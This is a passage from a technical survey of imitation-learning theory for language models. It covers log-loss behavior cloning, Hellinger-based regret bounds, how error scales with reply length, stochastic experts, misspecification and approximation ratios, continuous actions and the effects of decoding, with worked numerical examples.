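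The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of log loss, because the two tolerances have different units. Indicator loss is an average over steps, while the log loss here is a sum over the trajectory. If training leaves an excess log loss of 0.001 per token (using natural logarithms), the sum is 0.1 for a reply of 100 tokens and 1 for a reply of 1,000. The general version of the Hellinger bound adds twice this sum, so at 1,000 tokens it allows the maximum distance of 2 and guarantees nothing. The bound therefore depends on length again if the excess loss per token stays fixed as replies get longer.

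### What parameter sharing contributes

Combining the two results gives a regret of at most 8R log(|Π|/δ)/n for a deterministic expert. This bound can still depend on H through the reward range R or the number of policies |Π|.

Suppose a problem has 100 states and 2 actions. A learner that applies one rule at every step chooses among 2^100 deterministic policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 69. If the learner needs a separate rule for each of 100 steps, it chooses among 2^10,000 policies, and the logarithm rises to about 6,931. More generally, log|Π| grows in proportion to H when each step has its own parameters, but it need not when the steps share them. In the table, which omits constants and δ, M is the number of policies in Π and M₁ is the largest number available at any single step.

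| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (R fixed) | R log M / n | R H log M₁ / n |
| Dense (R = H) | H log M / n | H² log M₁ / n |

The H² in the table agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound for learners that must learn the right action separately for each state and step. One factor of H comes from the reward and the other from having to learn each step separately, so their result doesn't conflict with a linear bound for learners that share parameters across steps. In 2021, Rajaraman and other colleagues found a linear rate for one family of such learners, whose policies are deterministic and depend linearly on features of the state.

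A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, belongs in the column for shared parameters. But its weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many policies. The theory therefore counts policies as one if their log-probabilities differ by less than a small tolerance. The tolerance has to shrink as H grows, because small differences add up over a trajectory. For a simple log-linear policy with d parameters, D² is of order d log(Hn)/n, so it depends on length only logarithmically. For much richer sets of policies, the count can rise so quickly as the tolerance shrinks that the bound grows as a power of H.

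A language model with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^16,000,000,000 policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With this count, the bound guarantees a D² of 0.01 only after more than two trillion independent demonstrations. Trained networks usually generalize far better than this count suggests, so the bound is more useful for showing how regret scales with length than for estimating a particular model's regret. Even the scaling result assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly. If none does, there is an additional error that more data cannot remove.

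### Experts who choose at random

The disagreement measure ρ is useless for a stochastic expert, because such an expert disagrees with itself. If it chooses between two equally good words at ten points in a reply, two independent sets of choices differ somewhere 99.9% of the time. For this case, Foster and colleagues use the variance of the expert's results. Let $V^\star_h(s)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onward before the expert chooses its action, and $Q^\star_h(s,a)$ the expected reward after it has chosen $a$. Then

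$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\left(Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)-V^\star_h(s_h)\right)^2\right]$$

For text, if the score depends only on the prompt and the reply, σ² is the variance of the expert's total score on a given prompt, averaged over prompts. Random variation in wording adds to σ² only if it changes the score. If an expert answers each question like the one about the train correctly with probability 0.9, σ² is 0.09. If it always gets the same 90% of the questions right and the other 10% wrong, σ² is zero.

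When R is at least 1, regret is bounded for any small ε > 0 by

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{6\,\sigma^2 D^2}\;+\;O\!\left(R\log(R/\varepsilon)\right)D^2\;+\;\varepsilon$$

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which writes regret as the sum of the losses $V^\star_h-Q^\star_h$, averaged over the learner's trajectories. Over the expert's trajectories, the same sum has mean zero and variance σ². A general inequality then limits how much the mean can change when one distribution replaces another at distance D². Very large sums on a few trajectories would weaken the result, but under the expert the sum rarely exceeds the order of R, and the proof stops adding terms when it does.

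Since D² is of order log|Π|/n, the square-root term shrinks only as 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth requires a hundred times as much data. With σ² = 0.09 and the earlier D² of 0.0037, the term is 0.045, three times the bound for a deterministic expert.

The variance σ² is at most R², so under sparse reward the bound still doesn't explicitly depend on length. Under dense reward, σ can be as large as H, and the bound becomes H√(log|Π|/n). Guaranteeing a regret below one point then requires on the order of H² trajectories, compared with H for a deterministic expert. If regret is measured as a share of the maximum score, the amount of data needed still doesn't depend on length. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) starts from these two dense-reward rates to study learners that round continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, to a fixed set of values.

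No learning method can avoid the H² in every case. In the example that proves this, the expert makes one slightly biased coin toss at the start of each episode, and the outcome decides the reward at every later step. The learner knows neither the direction of the bias nor which outcome earns the reward, so it has to reproduce the expert's frequencies. The n demonstrations contain only n tosses, too few to detect a bias much smaller than 1/√n, and an error of that size lowers the expected reward by about H/√n points. If the expert makes a new toss every K steps, the data contain nH/K tosses and the unavoidable regret falls to about √(HK/n). With 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constant factors, the regret is 1 point when one toss decides the whole episode and 0.1 when each step has its own toss.

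Dense reward is therefore less of a problem when no single choice matters much. If no action can change the expected total reward by more than μ̃ in either direction, then σ² is at most μ̃²H, and for a fixed μ̃ the number of trajectories needed grows only linearly with H. Unlike the recoverability μ, μ̃ also accounts for actions that turn out better than the expert's.

For experts who choose at random, Rajaraman and colleagues had found a faster rate of 1/n in problems with few states and actions. The two results are compatible because the faster rate applies to regret averaged over many possible datasets, where positive and negative errors cancel. In the coin-toss example, regret on a particular dataset can still be of order 1/√n with probability at least 1/8. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound for problems like text generation, where the state is the sequence of past actions.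 For any expert and any reward, they show that there is a second policy very similar to the expert. Even with enough demonstrations for the square-root term to dominate, no learner can reliably avoid regret of order √(σ²/n) in every case, when either policy may be the one demonstrated and the reward may be the original or its negative.

### Can asking the expert improve these rates?

In the older comparison, DAgger's bound was better than that of cloning by a factor of R/μ. To make the comparison fair, Foster and colleagues also analyze a version of DAgger that uses log loss. For a deterministic expert, its regret is at most of order

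$$\mu\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\log(|\Pi_h|H/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available at step $h$. With separate parameters, the logarithms of $|\Pi_h|$ add up to log|Π|, so DAgger still replaces R with μ, apart from a logarithmic factor. With shared parameters, each step's set can be about as large as the whole of Π. The sum is then about H log|Π|, and the bound is of order μH log|Π|/n. If there are 100 steps with a point each and μ is 1, asking the expert improves the bound about a hundredfold with separate parameters and not at all with shared ones. Nearly all practical imitation learning uses shared parameters.

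Comparing upper bounds can't rule out a better interactive method, so the paper also proves a lower bound. In its example, each episode starts in a common state or, with probability 1/(56n), in a rare one, and stays there whatever the learner does. The expert is one of two candidates that act alike in the common state and differently in the rare one. The learner can earn reward only in the rare state, where it gets one point for each step at which it chooses the expert's action. With a probability of about 98%, none of the n training episodes starts in the rare state, and the learner has to guess how the expert acts there. If it guesses wrong, it loses H points whenever an episode starts in the rare state, which gives an expected regret of order H/n.

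Asking the expert doesn't help, because the learner cannot reach the rare state to ask about it. Knowing how the environment works doesn't help either, and the problem remains even though mistakes in this example are easy to undo (the recoverability μ is only 1). For a language model, the rare state could be an unusual kind of prompt, and feedback on the model's answers to other prompts may not show what the expert would do with this one. Counting only the episodes in which the learner asks the expert changes the result by at most a logarithmic factor. The coin-toss bound for stochastic experts also holds for interactive methods.

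These results show that no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of policies at once, though one could still do much better on particular problems. They also assume that the learner is trying to match the expert who supplied the demonstrations. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, drop this assumption. In their model, the demonstrator follows a good policy but at each step has probability η of taking an action drawn from a noise distribution instead. The learner has to match the good policy without the noise.

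Log-loss cloning still gets close to the noisy demonstrator, but the goal is now to imitate the expert without the noise. If noise affects 1% of tokens, only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens has no noise. Sriraman and colleagues prove that once the noise rate η exceeds about 1/H, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with H, even if the learner knows the noise level and distribution. If the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, on the order of H² episodes are enough. Because the learner acts without the noise, it can reach the late states of a clean run, which the noisy demonstrations rarely cover. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, on-policy distillation did much better than cloning when the expert was noisy and about as well when it was not.

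### Four experiments

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained an imitator on demonstrations from an expert neural network and repeated this with episodes of different lengths. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert but started from random weights, so realizability held by design. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every length. Under the theory, regret should then depend on the episode length H only if the expert becomes harder to learn as H grows.

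In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure earns reward for walking to the right, regret stayed roughly the same as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, where the player destroys enemy ships, regret fell slightly as episodes lengthened from 50 to 300 steps. The authors suggest it fell because longer episodes contain more training data. In both tasks, the expert always took its single preferred action, and longer episodes required no new skills.

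The experiments are weaker evidence for log loss itself. Training with squared error worked about as well in Walker2d, possibly because the two losses are nearly equivalent for the kind of policy used there. The authors also tracked a single Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps. Both the Hellinger distance and the loss on held-out demonstrations predicted the imitator's reward well. When they trained with squared error, the held-out loss predicted reward less reliably, but the Hellinger distance still predicted it well.

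Regret rose slightly with H in a car task, where the imitator had to change lanes to avoid obstacles and earned one point for reaching the goal. In the remaining task, the closest to language modeling, a small GPT-2 model completed strings of three types of brackets. It had to close the brackets in the correct order and earned one point if the finished string was valid. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret clearly grew with the number of symbols the model had to write. The introduction to the published paper nevertheless describes the imitator's performance on this task as "largely independent of H", with the caveat that the results are more nuanced.

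The authors attribute the growth to the difficulty of the task. Longer strings require the model to keep track of more open brackets, so the expert is a more complex policy and D² is larger for the same number of demonstrations. As a proxy for complexity, they took the logarithm of the multiplied norms of the expert's weight matrices, which measure the overall size of the weights. This figure rose with H for the brackets and much less for the car. That result supports their explanation only indirectly, because they report the Hellinger distance itself only for Walker2d. They expect the same explanation to hold for large language models. Where errors do build up over long outputs, they think the likely cause is that the architecture, data or optimization makes it hard to get D² small, rather than a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

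## What happens when the model cannot represent the text source it imitates?

The length-independent bound for log-loss cloning assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the text source. When it can't, the error that remains even with unlimited data can grow with the length of the text.

### Why an exact match is unlikely

Rohatgi and colleagues name two cases where the expert may lie outside the set of policies the learner can represent. In pre-training, a network with a fixed number of weights has to approximate everyone who has written on the internet. In distillation, the student is often much smaller than its teacher.

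A model may be unable to reproduce some text because of how the author produced it. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use the example of a sentence that states a large number and then lists its prime factors. An author can write such sentences easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to state the product first and then factor it, and no efficient method is known for large enough numbers. A model with limited computation per token therefore cannot reproduce this text, however many examples it trains on. Much expert writing poses the same problem to a lesser degree because it omits the work behind it, as when a published proof doesn't record the months spent finding it.

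A model that only approximates the expert might still be good enough. The important question is whether training finds a model about as close to the expert as the closest one available.

### The approximation ratio

Let ε² be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution over whole replies and that of any model in the class Π. Rohatgi and colleagues look for guarantees of the form

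$$D^2\left(P_{\text{learner}},P_{\text{expert}}\right)\;\le\;C\,\varepsilon^2+\text{statistical error}$$

where the statistical error vanishes as the number of demonstrations n grows. The number C is the approximation ratio. If C is 1, a learner with enough data gets as close to the expert as the best model in the class. If C grows with the number of tokens H, the learner can end up far from the expert even though the class contains a good model. With unlimited data and a total reward between 0 and 1, regret is at most √C·ε, or 4Cε² if the expert is deterministic.

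### How next-token training can pick the worse model

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the best model has an error of ε², but next-token training produces one with an error of order ε²H, even with unlimited data. In the simplified version below, replies are 1,000 tokens long and ε² = 0.001.

Ordinary prompts make up 99.95% of all prompts, and the expert answers them with a thousand a's. The other 0.05% are rare prompts, which the expert answers with a thousand b's. The learner can represent only two models. Model A always answers ordinary prompts correctly, but on rare prompts it chooses every token by a fair coin toss. Model B always answers rare prompts correctly, but on ordinary prompts it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

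| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 0.05% | 20% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the expert | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Average log loss per reply | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Almost any user would prefer model A, but model B has the lower log loss, so training selects B once there are enough demonstrations. Model A gives the correct reply to a rare prompt a probability of 2^−1000, which adds 693 units of log loss each time such a reply appears in the data. This loss grows with the length of the reply, while model B's mistake adds 0.22 units at any length. With replies shorter than about 640 tokens, training would have selected model A. The Hellinger distance has a maximum, so once a model misses a reply, making that reply even less probable adds nothing to the distance.

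With these numbers, ε²H is 1 at 1,000 tokens, so a guarantee of that order does not rule out the learner losing the whole reward, even though the class contains a model that gets 99.95% of replies right.

A class with only two models is artificial. A real network could easily learn both kinds of reply, and the conflict arises only when limited capacity forces a trade-off between them. Log loss can then be lower for a model that is slightly worse on common text than for one that assigns almost no probability to some rare, long text.

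### An upper limit on the damage

The error cannot grow arbitrarily if no model in the class finds the expert's tokens too improbable. Let W be the largest factor by which the expert's probability for a token can exceed the probability that a model in the class gives it, in any state. If every model gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, W is at most a million. For a whole reply, the factor is at most $W^H$. With unlimited data, three inequalities then give a bound:

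$$D^2\left(P_{\text{learner}},P_{\text{expert}}\right)\le\text{KL}_{\text{learner}}\le\text{KL}_{\text{best}}\le(2+H\log W)\,\varepsilon^2$$

Both KL divergences are averages over the expert's replies, and "best" means the model closest to the expert in Hellinger distance. The first inequality holds for any two distributions. The second holds because log-loss training picks the model with the lowest KL divergence. The third is a standard result that KL divergence is at most (2 + log V) times the squared Hellinger distance when the probability ratio never exceeds V. Here V = $W^H$, so log V = H log W.

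For finite data, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is at most of order (H log W)/δ, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With H = 1,000, W = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.1, this is about 138,000. If we ignore constant factors, the bound is informative only when ε² is below roughly 0.00001.

The factor 1/δ arises because the sample may, by chance, contain unusually many of the replies that the best model handles badly. The paper shows that log-loss training cannot avoid this factor without a larger statistical error. However, a developer can remove it with little extra work by training several models on separate parts of the data and using the rest to choose among them with a more robust test.

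The dependence on W is also real. If the best model gives zero probability to a single token in the data, its log loss is infinite, so training will never select it. In distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are available, the developer can mix a small share of them into the student's probabilities inside the loss. This replaces log W with a term of order log(Hn) but does not remove the factor H.

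### A better method that is hard to compute

The robust test is the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed with colleagues. It compares models in pairs. For each reply in the data, let x be the candidate's probability for the whole reply divided by a rival's. The reply then counts against the candidate by

$$\tau(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator adds up these scores for every possible rival, notes the candidate's worst total, and picks the candidate whose worst total is lowest.

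In the example, a reply to a rare prompt now counts 1 against model A instead of 693, and a reply to an ordinary prompt counts about 0.056 in its favor. Since ordinary prompts are two thousand times as common, model A scores much better overall.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator achieves the same constant C at every length, with a statistical error of the same order as that of log-loss training in the realizable case. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to keep the error from growing with length. The proof gives C = 68, so if ε² is 0.001, the squared distance is at most 0.068 with unlimited data.

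Choosing among ten finished models this way takes only a hundred comparisons, but training a network is computationally harder because it means searching for the best candidate and its strongest rival at the same time. The score also depends on the product of H probability ratios, so it doesn't split into a sum over tokens as log loss does. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the teacher can replace all the rivals, which leaves a single minimization and still gives a constant C. Even this version isn't expected to be computationally efficient in general.

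### Can another loss avoid the growth?

Changing the per-token loss does not always bring C below order H. Rohatgi and colleagues study methods that choose the model's rule for each step in order, using only the expert's rules up to that step and the rules already chosen. Minimizing any sum of per-token losses is such a method when every step has separate parameters. They prove that for at least one class of models, all such methods have a C of at least order H, even if the learner knows the expert's probabilities perfectly. The result also covers some interactive methods, such as Forward, an older relative of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step.

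The barrier is a weaker result for language models than it sounds, partly because its construction uses different weights at each step, while transformers use the same weights throughout. The misspecification in the construction is also only 2^−H, which is about 10^−301 for 1,000 tokens. An error a thousand times larger would still be too small to notice. The barrier therefore rules out a constant ratio of error to misspecification, but it does not show that per-token losses cause errors of any practical size. The example with models A and B produces large errors, but it applies only to log loss. The paper describes finding a stronger construction as an open problem.

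They also ask whether any efficient algorithm, per-token or not, could do much better. To make the question precise, they study autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of the next token is

$$\pi_\theta(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})\;\propto\;\exp\left(\langle\theta,\phi(x,a_{1:h})\rangle\right)$$

Here φ turns the text into a fixed list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights θ. This resembles training only the last layer of a transformer. If the expert belongs to this class, ordinary gradient ascent on the log-likelihood learns it efficiently.

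If the expert lies outside the class, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a C that is constant or grows like a power of log H, assuming that learning parities with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe. In that problem, each example consists of random bits and a report of whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones, and some of the reports are wrong. The result holds even for algorithms that may return a model outside the class. It doesn't rule out a C of order √H, and it doesn't apply when the learner can see the expert's probabilities, as in many forms of distillation.

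For a vocabulary of two tokens, the paper gives an algorithm that reduces C to order H/K by learning blocks of K tokens at a time, but its running time rises steeply with K. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, blocks of ten reduce C from order 1,000 to order 100.

### Other ways to measure the misfit

The growth in C depends on the measure of distance. If the class contains a model close to the expert in χ² divergence, the error of log-loss training is at most on the order of that divergence plus the usual statistical error, with no factor of H. The χ² divergence is the average, over texts the expert writes, of the expert's probability divided by the model's, minus 1. It penalizes a model very heavily for giving a low probability to something the expert writes. For model A it is about 10^297, so the bound is too large to be useful in the example.

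Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the growth in C is an artifact of Hellinger distance. When they measure both the learner's error and the best model's error in KL divergence, C no longer grows with length, because the KL divergence of a whole reply equals the sum of the divergences at each token. The statistical error now grows in proportion to H, even with shared parameters, but more data can reduce it.

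In the example, model B has the lower KL divergence, 0.22 compared with 0.35 for model A. Training selects model B and C is 1, yet a fifth of model B's replies are wrong. The result of Xu and colleagues therefore doesn't help a user who cares about the share of correct replies, because the model with the lowest KL divergence may have a much lower share than another model. Their bound on regret, √(KL/2), is 0.33 for model B.

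All of these measures can also be too pessimistic, because they cover the worst case over all possible rewards. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes an expert whose outputs are points scattered around (−2, 2), and a learner that can center its outputs only on the vertical line through zero. If the reward depends only on height, a learner centered on (0, 2) with the same spread as the expert loses no reward, even though the total variation distance between them is 0.68.

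Questions with many correct answers raise a similar issue. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that maximum likelihood can fail even when the set of possible reward functions is small, if the expert's way of choosing among correct answers is complex. Another learner succeeds without having to match the expert's whole distribution, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of reward functions.

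For pre-training, the largest problem may be the size of ε². Suppose the best model's next-token distribution is off by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 at every token, whatever text came before. Over 1,000 tokens, the squared distance is then 1.99, almost the maximum of 2, so even a guarantee with C = 1 rules out almost nothing. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pre-training, and ask for one that still gives useful guarantees when the misfit is large.

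### Evidence from simulated robots

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measured the effect of episode length when a student cannot copy its expert exactly. The tasks were to make a simulated two-legged walker run and to make a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid walk. The expert had the simulation's full state, while the student had only the three most recent observations. They varied the episodes from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. They divided regret by the student's average error in predicting the expert's actions, so that a rise in this ratio with length would indicate compounding.

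Regret rose strongly with length under behavior cloning and less under DAgger. In earlier experiments by Foster and colleagues on similar tasks, where the student had the same architecture as the expert, regret depended little on length. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of length dependence than a shortage of data.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong, because it comes from comparing two papers that used different experts and setups. No experiment changed only whether the student could represent the expert. Song and colleagues also trained with squared error instead of log loss.

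These experiments used robots, and the robot's expert acts on information that the student doesn't have. For text, the expert is by definition the distribution of the next token given the text so far, which already averages over whatever the writers knew but didn't write down. A language model that reads the whole text so far therefore has all the input this expert has. It fails to match the expert because its size and computation are limited, so the slopes measured on robots are weak evidence of how fast errors would grow in text.

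The paper also shows that the student's error can grow with episode length even if C is constant. Suppose each observation is misleading with probability δ and the state changes completely at random at every step. In the worst case, even the best student's total variation distance from the expert over H steps is of order δH until it nears its maximum. With δ = 0.001, lengthening an episode from 50 to 450 steps raises this distance from about 0.05 to 0.45, up to a constant factor. Asking the expert for more advice cannot help, because the student lacks the information needed to follow that advice.

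### A guarantee without realizability

Cao and Vempala reach a more optimistic result without assuming that the model can represent the text source. They ask whether a test can tell generated text from real text. The test receives the real text up to some point, followed by k tokens that are either real or generated by the model, and it outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for real tokens and for generated ones, averaged over all starting points in the document.

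The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. It assumes that training finds a network with the lowest expected log loss possible within given limits on size and running time. The developer picks a size at random from a suitable range, trains a network of that size, and then trains a slightly larger one. If the larger network lowers the loss per token by less than ε²/4k, where ε is the largest advantage a test may have, the developer keeps the smaller one. With probability at least 0.9, the developer needs to train only these two sizes, and no test that a recurrent network of bounded size and running time can carry out has an advantage above ε.

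The proof uses a successful test to improve the model. If a test has an advantage of α, making the model less likely to write the passages that the test flags lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k, and a slightly larger network can make this correction. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss per token by ε²/4k, no test has an advantage above ε. The developer does not need to know what the tests are. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 per token.

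The required size is of order k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the test, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. However, the bound on running time is roughly 10^4,000 steps for k = 10 and ε = 0.1, if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1. The factoring example suggests that a long running time is unavoidable, because a small test can check a list of prime factors that no known efficient model could write. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data training needs or that gradient descent would find the lowest loss.

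This result is still compatible with the failure of log loss in the earlier example. Model B gets the first token wrong in 20% of replies. A test can detect this only if it starts at the first token, because at the other 999 starting points it receives a real first token. The test's average advantage over all 1,000 starting points is only 0.0002. Model B therefore passes every test at ε = 0.001, even though 20% of its replies are wrong.

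To cover a whole reply of 1,000 tokens, k has to be 1,000. The definition divides the advantage of a test starting at the first token by 1,000, so ε has to be 0.00001 to keep every such advantage at or below 1%. The bound on the network's size is then on the order of 10^29 nodes.

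## Which other assumptions hold for token-by-token generation?

Besides realizability, the bounds depend on how one state leads to the next, what counts as an action, how predictable the expert is, how many policies the learner chooses from, how it picks its tokens, and whether it sees what the expert saw. Text meets some of the assumptions about these better than robotics does. Where text fails to meet one, the bound may be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

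### Texts that never merge

Appending a token is deterministic, but two texts that differ never become the same again. This rules out bounds that count states and methods that steer the learner back to states the expert visited, so a model can recover only by regaining expected reward. Suppose the expert never makes an arithmetic slip, while the model makes one with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens and corrects nine out of ten before it answers. About 63% of the model's replies contain a slip, so its total variation distance from the expert is at least 0.63. Only 9.5% of its answers are wrong, so a bound based on total variation is far too pessimistic here.

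The recoverability μ accounts for corrections, but it assumes that the expert makes them. A model trained only on flawless solutions may be unable to correct a slip, and its failures then raise the error rate on the states it reaches.

Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which repairing a mistake is much easier than avoiding it. The expert chooses its first action according to a complicated random pattern, but the rule for the second action is simple. A learner with only demonstrations has to reproduce the pattern, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the pattern's complexity. DAgger can get the first action wrong, query the expert for the second, and reach zero regret after a few episodes. This advantage doesn't come from a long horizon, since the problem has only two steps.

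When a model uses tools or talks to a user, the next state also depends on the tool's output or the user's reply. The log-loss bound still holds, provided that output or reply depends only on the text so far.

### Tokens and steering angles

When actions are continuous, small errors can grow exponentially, even in stable systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems where each action is a list of real numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. In these systems, the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially fast, whether the expert is steering or nobody is. The expert is deterministic and acts similarly in similar states.

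Even so, they construct problems where a learner with enough data can make its average error ε on the expert's states arbitrarily small and still fail when it acts. If the learner's policy is smooth and either deterministic or subject to the same noise in every state, its worst-case cost is at least of order 1.05^H · ε, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces such a policy, even if the method is given the cost function.

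In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and can't tell from the demonstrations which one is real. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well will have its errors amplified in one of the two systems.

This construction assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that if the dynamics were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable. The assumption doesn't hold for token-by-token generation, where the effect of appending a token is known exactly.

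More importantly, a token can match the expert's exactly. With continuous actions, a learner can estimate a smooth function from n samples with an error of about 1/n and still almost never hit the exact value. Its total variation distance from a deterministic expert is then 1 at every step, and the bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues don't rule out the maximum possible loss. A language model can match a deterministic expert's token 99.9% of the time. After each match, the text is exactly what the expert would have produced, despite any small error in the model's probabilities. Regret is then at most RHε, so it can't grow exponentially in H for a given ε.

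The problem can return when tokens stand for continuous quantities. A model that controls a robot by writing joint angles has to round them, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rounding errors can compound exponentially too. In their simulations, the errors grew less when the learner committed to several actions at a time. They prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids most of the compounding if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

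### Writers who choose at random

Human writers don't always continue a text in the same way, so the fast rate for deterministic experts doesn't apply to human text. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the expert gets each question right half the time, which gives the largest possible variance, σ² = 0.25. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, the squared Hellinger distance D² must be at most 0.0025 under the bound for deterministic experts, and at most about 0.000067 under the leading term of the bound for random experts. Reaching the smaller distance takes roughly 37 times as many demonstrations.

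In distillation, the developer can avoid this penalty by having the teacher always choose its most probable token. The student then learns from a deterministic expert, though that expert is a different policy from the one the teacher follows when it samples.

### How complex is a language model?

The number of candidate policies is the biggest problem. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of about 1.1 × 10^10. For a deterministic expert, the bound of 8R log|Π|/n falls below R, the most the learner could lose, only when the number of demonstrations n exceeds about 9 × 10^10. If the developer divides the computing budget efficiently between model size and data, a model of this size trains on around 20 billion tokens. With each 1,000-token document counted as one demonstration, that is 20 million demonstrations, and the bound requires more than 4,000 times as many.

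Only the half of the theory that predicts how small D² will be after training needs this count. The step from D² to regret holds for any policy, however the learner found it. In distillation, a developer can skip the prediction and estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio of the teacher's and the student's probabilities over new replies by the teacher. If the average is 0.0001 per token, the divergence is 0.1 over a reply of 1,000 tokens, and the total variation distance is at most √(0.1/2), or about 0.22. This doesn't work for human text, because nobody knows the probabilities of its source. The loss on new documents combines the model's error with the writers' unpredictability.

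The bound can also depend on the length of the chosen policy's description instead of the number of policies. The maximum likelihood proof gives every wrong policy the same share of the failure probability δ. The proof still works if a policy with a description of L bits gets a share proportional to 2^−L, as long as the code is fixed before anyone sees the data. L · ln 2 then replaces log|Π| for the policy that training selects. A model that can be described in fewer bits gets a tighter bound, however many other models its architecture could represent.

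In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found unusually short descriptions of models by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A student model uses a known random seed to generate numbered candidates for its own next batch of training data. A teacher model picks one so that the chosen batch follows the teacher's distribution, and the code records only that candidate's number. Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training and recover the student. The numbers take few bits to record when the two models nearly agree, so the code's length grows with how much the student learns, not with how many weights it has.

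For models trained with the efficient ratio of data to weights, the code was about 1 bit per weight, and less for larger models. At a given level of performance, larger models also had shorter codes in total. The table applies different code lengths to a model with a billion weights and a deterministic expert.

| Description | L · ln 2 | Demonstrations needed for a regret bound below R |
|---|---|---|
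| 16 bits per weight | 1.1 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^10 |
| 4 bits per weight | 2.8 × 10^9 | 2.2 × 10^10 |
| 1 bit per weight | 6.9 × 10^8 | 5.5 × 10^9 |

Even with the shortest code, the bound requires about 275 times as many demonstrations as the example has documents. The code also describes the student, which only approximates a model trained directly on the data.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents, which gives informative guarantees for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights. Earlier bounds relied on compression so severe that the compressed models wrote poor text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the token-based bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical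 case with 3 bits per weight, the bound on the gap between expected and training loss is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). For comparison, the training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats. With 1 bit per weight and no loss from compression, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.66 nats.

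These results help explain why large models predict new text well, but they don't restore the guarantee for whole replies. A gap of 0.66 nats per token adds up to 660 nats over 1,000 tokens, but the bound √(KL/2) is informative only if the total KL divergence is below 2. Finzi and colleagues note that their bounds limit only the per-token gap, and that the connection to full sequences is not yet understood.

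### Decoding changes the policy

The bounds apply to a model that samples each token from its learned probabilities. Many applications instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or truncated decoding, which discards the least probable tokens before sampling. With either method, the same weights produce a different policy from the one the bounds cover.

Suppose a model has copied its expert perfectly, and truncation discards tokens with a total probability of 1% at every step. The expert uses at least one discarded token in 63% of its 100-token replies, and the truncated model never does. Truncation therefore raises the total variation distance between them from zero to 0.63. The truncated model may write better text than the expert if the discarded tokens are mostly mistakes, but we can't tell that from a bound on the distance.

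If the expert is deterministic, greedy decoding has nearly as good a guarantee as sampling. Its reply can differ from the expert's only on prompts where the model assigns at least one of the expert's tokens a probability of one half or less. The expert's whole reply then also has a probability of at most one half, so the squared Hellinger distance on that prompt is at least 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The share of such prompts is therefore at most 1.7D², and regret is at most 1.7R · D².

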